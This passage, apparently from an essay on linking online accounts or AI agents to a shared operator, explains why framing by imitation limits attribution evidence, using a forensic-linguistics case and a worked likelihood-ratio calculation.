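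An AI agent is probably easier to frame than a person. Someone who wants to write like a Claude agent can use Claude, and then only has to guess the persona. People who imitate another person's writing often copy its obvious features but miss subtler ones. Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie, sent emails in her name for almost three years and copied her frequent use of semicolons. As Zeng and Nini recount, forensic linguists noticed that he and Debbie used them for different grammatical purposes. Two agents running on the same model might not differ in that way.

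Signals that are hard to hide aren't always hard to fake. A common goal is the hardest signal for an operator to give up, but anyone can fake one by posting a link to somebody else's website. An outsider can also send coins to a stranger's wallet but can't spend from it, so outgoing payments are better evidence than incoming ones. Private information, cookies and a model provider's billing records are also hard to fake, because someone trying to frame another person would need access to that person's accounts or machines.

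Framing also limits how much copyable signals can prove together. In the earlier example, four signals had a combined likelihood ratio of 500,000, which gave odds of 50 to 1 that two accounts shared an operator. Now suppose that in one unrelated pair out of 100,000, one account is deliberately copying all four signals from the other. The ratio becomes

1 / (1/500,000 + 1/100,000) ≈ 83,000

and the odds fall to about 8 to 1. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 is a frame-up, the odds are roughly even. Adding a fifth signal that the framer can also copy barely helps, because the ratio can never exceed 10,000. None of these studies estimates how common frame-ups are, and the rate is presumably much higher for a company with determined rivals than for two accounts picked at random.
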